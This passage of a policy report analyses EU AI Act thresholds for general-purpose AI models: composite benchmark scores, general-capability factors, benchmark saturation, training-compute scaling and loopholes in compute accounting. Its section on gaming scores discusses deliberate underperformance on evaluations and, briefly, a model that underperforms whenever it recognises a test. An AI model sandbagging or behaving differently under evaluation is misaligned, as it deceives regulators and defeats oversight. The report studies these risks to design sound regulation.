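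Burden and colleagues tested the framework on 15 models, all of them language models. They did not apply it to a speech transcriber, a weather model or a protein model, so their results cannot show whether the framework separates general models from specialised ones.

### A composite score for high-impact capabilities

The test for the upper tier measures general capability openly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest a basket of six public benchmarks and combine the results into one number. They demonstrated the method on 33 models with four of the benchmarks:

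- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects
- GPQA Diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
- MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a mathematics collection
- HumanEval, short programming exercises

The other two benchmarks test agents on software repair and machine-learning work. They cost more to run, so Hobbhahn and colleagues would use only a subset of the problems in each.

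Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the scores using principal component analysis. They start with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate. They then compute the weighted sum of the columns that preserves as much as possible of the differences between the models. This gives each model a single number, which could replace its four scores with almost no loss if models that did well on one benchmark always did well on the others, but would lose most of the information if the benchmarks were unrelated.

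In their data, the best weighted sum (the first principal component) accounts for 69% of the variance, a measure of how much the scores differ. The second and third account for another 18% and 6%. With scores written as fractions, the first component is:

composite = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Subtracting 5.25 gives an average model in the sample a score of about zero. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues set the threshold at GPT-4o's score, 0.99. Take a model that scores 0.80, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.92 on the four benchmarks:

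2.08 + 1.96 + 1.61 + 1.82 − 5.25 = 2.22

It is well above the threshold. A weaker model with scores of 0.65, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.80 falls below it:

1.69 + 1.31 + 1.04 + 1.58 − 5.25 = 0.37

The statistics add little to a plain average here. After rescaling, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% of the total weight. The plain averages are 0.64 for GPT-4o, 0.76 for the stronger example and 0.58 for the weaker one, and they lead to the same classification. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer an alternative with almost equal weights that more people would understand.

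To save money, a developer would run the benchmarks in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be exempt without further testing. The next stage would exempt models that scored below 40% on GPQA or 45% on MATH level 5, although it is not entirely clear from the wording whether a model must score below one limit or both. The weaker example above scores exactly at all three limits, so it would go on to the full calculation and fall short there.

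### The reference model and the quality of the data

Because the Act's standard for high-impact capabilities moves with the frontier, the threshold depends on which model the regulator uses as its reference. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily, as of February 2025. By July they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic references.

Nine of the 33 models reach GPT-4o's score, including GPT-4o itself. Only two reach o1-preview's score of 2.79 (o1-preview is an early version of o1). If o1-preview were the reference, the model that scored 2.22 would leave the tier. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to update the threshold every six months, so models would drop out regularly.

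Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.52, below even the lower threshold, so the composite would remove it from the upper tier. It may no longer have been a leading model by 2025, as the composite indicates, but falling behind other models does not make a model less general. A cut-off of 4.0 on the generality test would wrongly imply that it does.

The scores contain errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, has a score of 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly higher than o1-preview. Some entries are estimates used to fill gaps in the data, which may explain Llama's score. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the table as a proof of concept and say that real use would require much more careful testing.

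They tested the ranking by adding random errors of about five percentage points to the scores, and most of it stayed intact, with a rank correlation of 0.91. That correlation means about 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. Such changes are harmless at the top and bottom of the ranking, but near the threshold they would determine which models are subject to upper-tier duties.

### Is there one general factor?

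A composite score is informative about tasks it doesn't include only if performance on different tasks is correlated. Psychologists have studied this correlation in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human test scores.

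The pattern is usually stronger in language models. Krakauer found that one component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. Studies with more models give lower figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the general factor accounted for 65.6% in Ilić and Gignac's 2024 study of 591 models.

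The share also depends on which tests are included. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed a wider mix that included vision and computer use, and the first component explained only about half the variance. Separately, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Squaring the second figure gives 0.46, so a model's rank in one category accounts for a little under half of the variation in its rank in another. That relationship is strong enough for a first estimate, but a model could easily be unexpectedly good or bad at something nobody tested.

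Scores on different tests are correlated partly because developers improve their models at everything at once. A sample that mixes models from 2023 and 2025 will therefore show all the scores rising together, even if the abilities are otherwise unconnected. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the general component fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high.

The component may also be explaining less of the variation between models over time. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those released in the following six months, and 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. The last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. If the decline is real, a single number will describe new models less well than old ones.

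The second component in Epoch AI's analysis, though only borderline significant, supports the same conclusion. Models that score highly on it are good at working as agents but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the component's name, "Claudiness".

Epoch AI uses Claudiness to distinguish two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on everything, so improving it improves the model at every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

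In the deep world, a developer would find it hard to build a strong model that stayed weak in one subject, so a high composite score would give regulators reason to worry about untested abilities too. In the contingent world, a high score would mainly mean that the developer had worked on the tested abilities. In either world, the score might not predict dangerous capability, which none of the four benchmarks tests directly.

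### Objections to the general factor

The ADeLe Team, which promotes its own method as the alternative, argues that factor analysis works better for people than for AI models. Human abilities have a stable structure, so a sample taken today resembles one taken ten years ago. AI models change within months, and a factor appears only if the models in the sample differ on it. If every current model read English almost perfectly, reading would not show up as a factor, however important it was. An ability that no model had yet would not show up either.

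The tests also need to be varied, because a study that relies heavily on mathematics and reasoning can't find a factor for social understanding. Different studies have found one, two or three factors, and the ADeLe Team attributes these conflicting results to changing models and narrow tests. It adds that so few factors fit poorly with the uneven abilities people see in language models.

Benchmarks may not measure what their names suggest, either. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that benchmark designers claimed to test with those the questions required. For MMLU-Pro, the overlap was 17%, or one ability out of six. A composite score built from such benchmarks can rank models sensibly without showing which abilities produced the ranking.

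These studies are also of limited use in law because they all examine language models. A general factor among language models is evidence that one score can summarise models that are already general. This evidence does not extend to a narrow biology model, because most of the tests could not be run on such a model.

### What saturation has done to the benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks (*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026, as reported in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026).

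The benchmarks in the proposed composite were already close to this point in 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH level 5 in the demonstration. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025 and MMLU-Pro might follow before long. They called GPQA Diamond "clearly not saturated" in February 2025, but the curve Krakauer fitted to the best scores through that year levels off at 92%.

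Saturation compresses the top of the composite scale. A model with perfect scores on all four benchmarks would get 4.90, one that scored 97% on each would get 4.60, and one that scored 95% on each would get 4.39. The gap between the last two is a tenth of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini, even if the 97% model is far better at problems harder than those in the benchmarks.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would replace a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. That rule may trigger too late. If 6% of the answers in the official key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 94%, and the rule will never trigger with the ceiling at 100%. The proposal lets the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases, but the regulator first has to find out how many answers are wrong. Replacing a benchmark also changes the formula, so GPT-4o's score of 0.99 would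 not apply to the new basket, and the regulator would have to retest the reference model and many others.

Epoch AI's index of general capability deals with saturation by linking many benchmarks on one scale. Old benchmarks separate the weak models, new ones separate the strong, and models tested on both link the two sets of benchmarks. The ADeLe Team objects that the scale is unstable, because adding models or benchmarks can shift every model's score. A developer's model could then cross a legal threshold because another developer had released a model.

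ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, but its battery has few questions at level 5 and none rated higher. An ability score above 5, such as o1's, is therefore extrapolated from easier questions. In its 2026 account, the ADeLe Team still presents the original 15 models, of which o1 is the strongest, and asks other researchers to help build a version for newer models and agents. Later tests raised the number of profiled models to 21, none of them a Claude model. The AI Office could not use these profiles to classify the leading models it supervises today.

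*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* proposes a way to get more information from old questions by looking at how a model solves them. The researchers selected questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They gave another language model the full transcripts of correct solutions, two at a time, and had it judge which came from the more capable model. They used these judgments to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed each new model was as good as the average older one.

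The method is not yet reliable enough for a legal threshold. When the researchers repeated the exercise for earlier periods in mathematics and science, it did no better than the simple assumption in four cases out of ten. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, the kind of new model a regulator would most want to identify. Hiding the model's reasoning also made the error three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science. Many companies do not publish their models' reasoning, but the Commission could ask for it under its power to demand information.

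### Gaming a score near the threshold

Developers have the strongest incentive to make a model look weaker when it scores just above a legal threshold, because a small loss of performance then removes all the extra duties. On the composite, a developer would do best to lose points on GPQA, which has the largest weight. A model with a score of 1.10 needs to lose a little over 0.11 to fall below GPT-4o's 0.99. That takes a drop of 3.4 percentage points on GPQA, or about seven of its 198 questions, which nobody would notice in ordinary use.

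The staged procedure makes evasion even easier. For example, a small reasoning model that scores 66% on MMLU-Pro, 75% on GPQA, 90% on MATH level 5 and 95% on HumanEval has a composite of 2.87, higher than o1-preview's. If the developer lowers its MMLU-Pro score to 64%, the model is exempt at the first stage and nobody calculates the composite. The regulator could prevent this by exempting only models that also do poorly on a second, quite different benchmark.

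Burden and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their generality test. Suppose a model scores 4.6, 4.6, 4.05 and 3.5 in the four domains. It qualifies under a rule that requires 4.0 in three of the four, but losing 0.06 in the third domain would be enough to escape the rule. If the rule instead required an arithmetic mean of 4.0, the model, with a mean of 4.19, would have to lose more than 0.75 in total across the domains, and customers would be more likely to notice.

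A developer can lower a model's score by making the model worse, for instance by training it to fail the test questions, or by testing it badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and hope that statistical analysis or whistleblowers would expose violations. To prevent poor testing, they would prescribe the exact procedure, including the form of the prompt and the number of runs. They expect this to work better for question-and-answer benchmarks than for tests of agents, whose results depend heavily on the software around the model.

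They also rely on reputation, since a low score makes a product look weak. This deterrent can fail because developers often advertise results from elaborate setups, in which the model sees 32 worked examples or makes eight attempts. The proposed official procedure allows no examples and only one attempt at a question in each run. A company could therefore advertise a high score and file a much lower one, and both would be genuine. The regulator would have trouble telling how much of the difference came from the procedure and how much from deliberate underperformance.

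Hidden questions would help detect training on the test. If a model does much worse on the public questions than on hidden ones of the same difficulty, somebody has probably trained it to fail them. If it does much better, the public questions may have leaked into the training data, which inflates the score and could put a model in the tier by mistake. Burden and colleagues also recommend rewording questions and running the tests in a controlled environment. They want the datasets to be public so that others can repeat the evaluation, but publication makes leaks more likely. A regulator could publish some questions and keep the rest hidden.

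The strongest remedy is to have the regulator repeat the test. Under Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal, if the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the provider says it used, the regulator's result counts. This would catch a developer that cut off the model's answers too early, as happened by accident with DeepSeek-R1, but not a developer that had weakened the model itself or a model that underperforms whenever it recognises a test. Repeating every test would be expensive, so the AI Office would do better to focus on models that score just below the threshold.

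## How closely training compute tracks capability

Every test in the previous section needs a finished model, but a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins. That is a large part of its appeal to the EU, California, New York and South Korea. Whether compute is a good trigger for regulation depends on how closely it tracks what a model can do, and it does so less closely now than when legislators chose their thresholds.

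### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates the size of a run to the model's loss, its average error in prediction. A language model's loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the words that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute increase. The pattern also holds across developers. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), one of the six expert studies for the Joint Research Centre, plots 231 language models, and the larger runs clearly reached lower losses.

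Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use a law in which loss depends on training compute, C, as follows:

loss ∝ C^(−0.15)

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 29%, since 10^(−0.15) is about 0.71. Training can't remove the rest, because most sentences could continue in several ways and no model could always predict the next word.

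Loss is a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates weakly with average performance over many tasks. This is enough to forecast scores on existing benchmarks, but compute does not reliably predict performance on a single task. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although for some of these the trend reversed at a still larger scale.

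Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly, partly because of how evaluators score them. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and is marked correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 98% it solves 82%. Steady improvement on single steps looks like a jump in the final score, and a regulator who saw only final scores would have had little warning of the jump.

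A developer can also improve a single skill with little extra compute. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training on synthetic problems raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. A model a tenth of that size reached 63%. But small models seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across different subjects. Compute therefore tracks breadth better than any one skill, which makes it less suitable for a law aimed at one or two dangerous skills.

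Even among the leading models, the overall ranking can differ from the ranking on a particular skill. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch's general capability index. Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept this imprecision and still consider compute the best first filter. It is a single number that a developer can easily calculate before training and a cloud provider can check without seeing the model. It also tracks cost: in 2024 they estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶. A threshold at that level leaves out most academic groups and small companies.

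*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, the AI newsletter Transformer's reply to critics, adds that regulators need some rule for deciding which models to test. At the first section's invented price of €2 million per evaluation, testing the 201 models that Epoch AI had identified above 10²³ FLOP by July 2025 would cost about €400 million, and testing 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP would cost €60 million.

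Regulators have little independent confirmation of training compute figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's rules and the former American order both rely on what developers report. Cloud companies already hold billing records that would show the size of a customer's run, and software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when customers are not trying to hide anything. Chips that count their own operations in a tamper-resistant way would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

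Developers' honest estimates of training compute also vary. Erben and colleagues compared the two standard methods, one based on chip hours and the other on parameters and tokens, for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A difference of that size could determine whether a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts as above a 10²⁵ threshold, but it matters little for a model at 10²⁶.

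Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe that stage, and that companies fine-tune their models too often to measure compute again each time. They also thought later training was too small to matter, because it usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Within months, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 exceeded that, using about 20% as much compute for later training as for pre-training.

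### Hooker's objection and the replies

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research lab of the language-model developer Cohere, set out the opposing case in a 2024 essay, which Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises for policymakers. She argues that compute has an uncertain and changing relationship with capability, and that capability is only a partial guide to risk. Better data, fine-tuning and new architectures can all improve a model without more compute. The risk also depends on where people use the model and what its developer has done to make it safe. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with those for infant birth weight, where doctors have clear evidence linking the measure to the harm.

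Cohere's main evidence is that some small models outperform much larger ones. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon, with 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beats BLOOM, with 176 billion. These comparisons use parameter counts rather than compute, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less. The smaller models are also newer. So the examples show that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, but they are weak evidence that compute makes no difference among models of the same age.

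Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's criticism overlooks the purpose of a threshold. The uncertain link between compute and risk is a good reason not to ban a model because of its compute, but a weaker reason not to test it. In a point-by-point reply to Hooker, Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, say the threshold need not cover every dangerous model because the Commission can designate a small model that turns out to be dangerous. But the Commission can do this only if it learns about the model, and developers have no duty to notify the Commission of models below the threshold.

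They respond to the objection that thresholds ignore data quality by saying that regulators should adjust the threshold as training becomes more efficient. That would normally mean lowering it, but they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and would lower it only as a last resort. Their proposal therefore answers the objection mainly through designation.

Transformer defends the threshold differently, arguing that a new danger should appear first above it because the most capable language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. That pattern has since had at least one exception. Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs.

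### How fast the required compute falls

Better algorithms and better data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though data may account for most of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates that roughly agree. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a factor of about four a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates about three, but for the compute needed to run models, not to train them.

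Newer estimates are higher. Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests an even higher figure. It considers only models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model, and measures how quickly the minimum compute for each level falls. This is close to what a regulator would want to know about how an ability spreads, but the overall figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

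The formula for applying such a factor is short. If reaching some ability took C₀ operations, and the requirement falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it takes:

C = C₀ / gᵗ

For an ability that required 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, two years of progress give the following results.

| Annual factor | Basis | Compute needed at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Ho's range | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
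| 3 | Roughly the older estimates | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 10²³ FLOP |
| 50 | High end of Ho's range | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 60 | MIRI | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

Ho's best guess implies that an ability that needed compute at the EU's upper threshold two years ago now needs only 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's indicative figure for calling a model general-purpose. Even with the lowest factor in the table, the same ability now needs only a quarter of the upper threshold.

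The range is wide because the data are poor. Developers often do not publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. Some researchers draw a line through the few models that reached a given score, and one such line implied a yearly factor of 30,000. Others fit a statistical model to many releases. Ho did this in an earlier paper, assuming that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. A critic showed that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

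OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. From this direct comparison, Ho calculates a lower rate of improvement in training efficiency, a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Developers also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which exaggerates the trend somewhat. All these estimates rely on general benchmarks, so none directly measures how much compute a model needs before it can help with a biological weapon.

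The gains may also depend on the size of the run. Ho describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer reached the same loss with 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating that trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000 times, though nobody ran the experiment near that scale. If large runs benefit most, small developers catch up more slowly than the average rate suggests, and the figures in the table are too low for them.

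### Reasoning training and longer thinking

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute. Reasoning training, the reinforcement learning behind models such as R1, changed that, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind. In its high-effort setting, OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH collection, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute, and that using the same amount for extra pre-training would have made almost no difference.

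OpenAI has not confirmed how it built o1, and part of the improvement came from having the model generate more reasoning before answering. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows the effect of training more clearly because the scores come from one model at different points in training. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

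Total training compute can be a misleading measure of capability even when it includes reasoning training, because one operation of reasoning training can add far more ability than one operation of pre-training. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training alone. Another uses 8 × 10²⁴ for pre-training and 8 × 10²³ for reasoning training, for a total of 8.8 × 10²⁴. Only the first model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although the second is probably much better at science and mathematics.

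Epoch AI found that reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. No company could sustain the faster rate for long. But Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in total training compute. Reasoning training works well only on a strong base model, so developers still need a minimum amount of pre-training compute. Above that minimum, pre-training compute has become a poorer guide to how capable the finished model is.

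Users can also make a model more capable after training by using more computation per request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. By their estimate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP normally uses around 10¹¹ operations per request, and at 10¹⁴ it might match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. For mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the usual amount can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

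Cost limits this for ordinary products, since a company with millions of customers cannot make every answer 1,000 times more expensive. It matters less to someone who needs only one good answer, such as an attacker looking for a flaw in a bank's software. Tools can also make a model more capable without extra training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's model a much better programmer by connecting it to a coding environment.

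### What the legal count leaves out

A compute threshold needs rules about which computation counts toward which model. If the rules leave out any computation that improves a model, developers can stay below the threshold without giving up capability or misreporting their compute.

Distillation is the clearest case of training compute failing to track capability. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the performance of its larger teacher and used 3% of the compute. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. The EU's count of training compute leaves out the teacher's training, so a company could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it off the market and sell only the smaller model.

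Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary widely. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one set of experiments in which it saved 60% of the compute and another in which it cut compute fiftyfold. They settle on a factor of about 10, based partly on how much smaller the student models are than their teachers, which is not quite the same as the compute saved. Multiplying that factor by the yearly ones in the table above would count some of the saving twice, because distillation is already one of the reasons the required compute has fallen.

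Synthetic data raises the same question. Generating the training text for Microsoft's phi-4 with a stronger model took about a quarter as much computation as pre-training. Reward models also take a lot of computation, and the EU's count excludes their training.

Erben and colleagues propose counting computation as training compute if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Working out each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it took 10¹¹, so counting only parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computation. The choice of rule also matters for current language models, because reasoning training has the model generate its own attempts.

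The two groups of researchers would repair the count differently.

| Computation | Pistillo and Villalobos | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute | Count it, but allow developers not to itemise techniques that together take less than 20% of the total |
| Distillation | Cover the student if its teacher is above the threshold, or use a threshold ten times lower | Count the teacher's computation in producing material specific to the student, but not the teacher's own training |
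| Enlarging an existing model | Lower the threshold by a factor of two to five | Count the largest run behind any model whose parameters it reuses |
| Reusable synthetic data | No proposal | Leave it out |
| Longer thinking at the time of use | Convert it to an equivalent amount of training compute and add it | Leave it out |

Pistillo and Villalobos try to adjust the compute count to reflect capability, so that equally capable models face the same duties. Their method needs conversion rates that nobody knows precisely and that change with each new technique. Their distillation rule also requires a developer to know the teacher model's compute, which it may not know if a competitor owns the teacher. Developers can't know before training how much computation customers will later use for the model's reasoning, so including it in the count would remove the early warning that makes compute attractive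 as a measure.

Erben and colleagues keep the count of training compute simple and accept that it will miss some capability. When a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of several existing models, they would count only the largest, so ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ FLOP, not 10²⁶. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way, but have seen no evidence of it. They would add up the compute if the developer instead merged the ten models into a single set of parameters, counting any shared starting model once. Their treatment of reusable synthetic data is looser than recital 111 of the Act, which lists generating such data among the activities that count.

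Both proposals can miss training that uses little compute but greatly improves capability. Pistillo and Villalobos chose 15% because, under their scaling law, 14.4% more compute lowers the loss by 2%, the smallest change they consider statistically detectable. But o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10%, and the model's scores on hard problems rose by 29 and 45 percentage points. Loss was the wrong measure for detecting that improvement. Erben and colleagues would let the authority demand a full count for techniques that concern it, but this helps only if the authority already knows which techniques to ask about.

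To catch false reports, they would require developers to estimate compute by both methods and would use the geometric mean of the two results. A developer that reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by one method and 1.26 × 10²⁵ by the other would have a total of about 1.06 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This could also lead to investigations of honest developers with better training methods, but a regulator concerned with capability would want to examine their models anyway.

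### A fixed threshold and a moving one

Over time, a fixed threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow. It still covers older models that no longer stand out, as well as new ones from companies for which 10²⁵ FLOP is a minor expense. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At Heim and Koessler's price, that would rent the chips for about 1,400 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, although the company spends much of the money on serving customers. The threshold also misses models that reach the same abilities with less compute by using more efficient methods.

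Regulators therefore have reasons both to raise and to lower the compute threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler list several reasons to raise it: tests may show that the covered models are harmless, society may learn to defend itself, and cheaper chips may bring in more small companies than an authority can supervise. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which would make it hard for the authority to plan its staffing.

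One alternative is to tie the threshold to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. The table compares three rules that all start at 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. It assumes that each year the largest runs grow fourfold, which is Heim and Koessler's figure for the long-term trend, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 10.

| Rule | Threshold after two years | Compute needed in 2024 for the same ability |
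|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 10²⁵ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Rises with the largest runs | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁷ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Falls with the compute required | 10²³ to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

A threshold that rises with the frontier keeps the list of covered models short and directs attention to new abilities. It also exempts models at least 144 times "larger", in 2024 terms, than those the law first covered. If an ability was dangerous when it first appeared, this rule stops covering models that have it just as more developers acquire it.

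Erben and colleagues also note that developers could not be sure where the threshold would be when they finished training, and that a leading company could influence it by announcing or concealing a large run. If the largest runs stop growing while models keep improving, as Ho observed, the threshold will stop moving too.

A threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient would keep tracking a given level of ability, but at 10²³ FLOP it would cover hundreds of models, many of them old and weak. The law could solve part of this problem by applying the lower threshold only to models trained after, for example, 2026, since a model from 2022 did not benefit from later methods. The authority would still have to choose a rate of decline from estimates that differ by a factor of 30.

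Periodic review avoids fixing the threshold's rate of change in advance. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. With training compute growing fourfold a year, each review would have to allow for a doubling before the next. Because training takes two to six months, they also suggest that the authority publish the range it expects for future thresholds, so that developers don't face a change of rules in the middle of a run. The AI Act permits revisions but, as Ansari notes, contains no formula for them.

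Nearly all of this evidence comes from general language models. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit specialised biology tools, such as programs that predict protein structures. These tools lack reliable scaling laws, depend more on data quality, and need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, so many more laboratories can build them. A compute threshold therefore works best on general models. A law without a generality condition would also cover large specialist models, but compute would be a much poorer guide to which of those could do harm.

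## Whether dangerous capability comes with general capability

A trigger based on generality makes sense only if general models are more likely than narrow ones to be dangerous. A trigger based on general capability assumes that models that do well on hard tasks overall also do well on hazardous ones. Either correlation can hold without one property causing the other. A correlation is enough for choosing which models to test, but it may break down when developers change how they train models.

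### Models that improve at everything

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general-capability score for dozens of language models and compared it with the models' results on safety tests. One test has multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. Scores on this test correlated strongly with general capability. But the test resembles an ordinary science exam, so part of the correlation may only mean that models with more factual knowledge also have more dangerous knowledge.

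Hobbhahn and colleagues cite an analysis in which three components, corresponding to general knowledge, reasoning and programming, explained 97% of the differences in language models' benchmark scores. None of the benchmarks tested dangerous biology, and Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding tests would be no use for assessing it. The result therefore supports a link between general capability and hacking, which partly involves programming, much more strongly than a link between general capability and biological weapons.

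Recent flagship models have improved in general and dangerous skills together. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes tests of an OpenAI model that selected organisations received in June 2026. With OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, the model beat every model SecureBio had tested before on three of four knowledge tests. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, set records in mathematics and science, according to OpenAI. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%.

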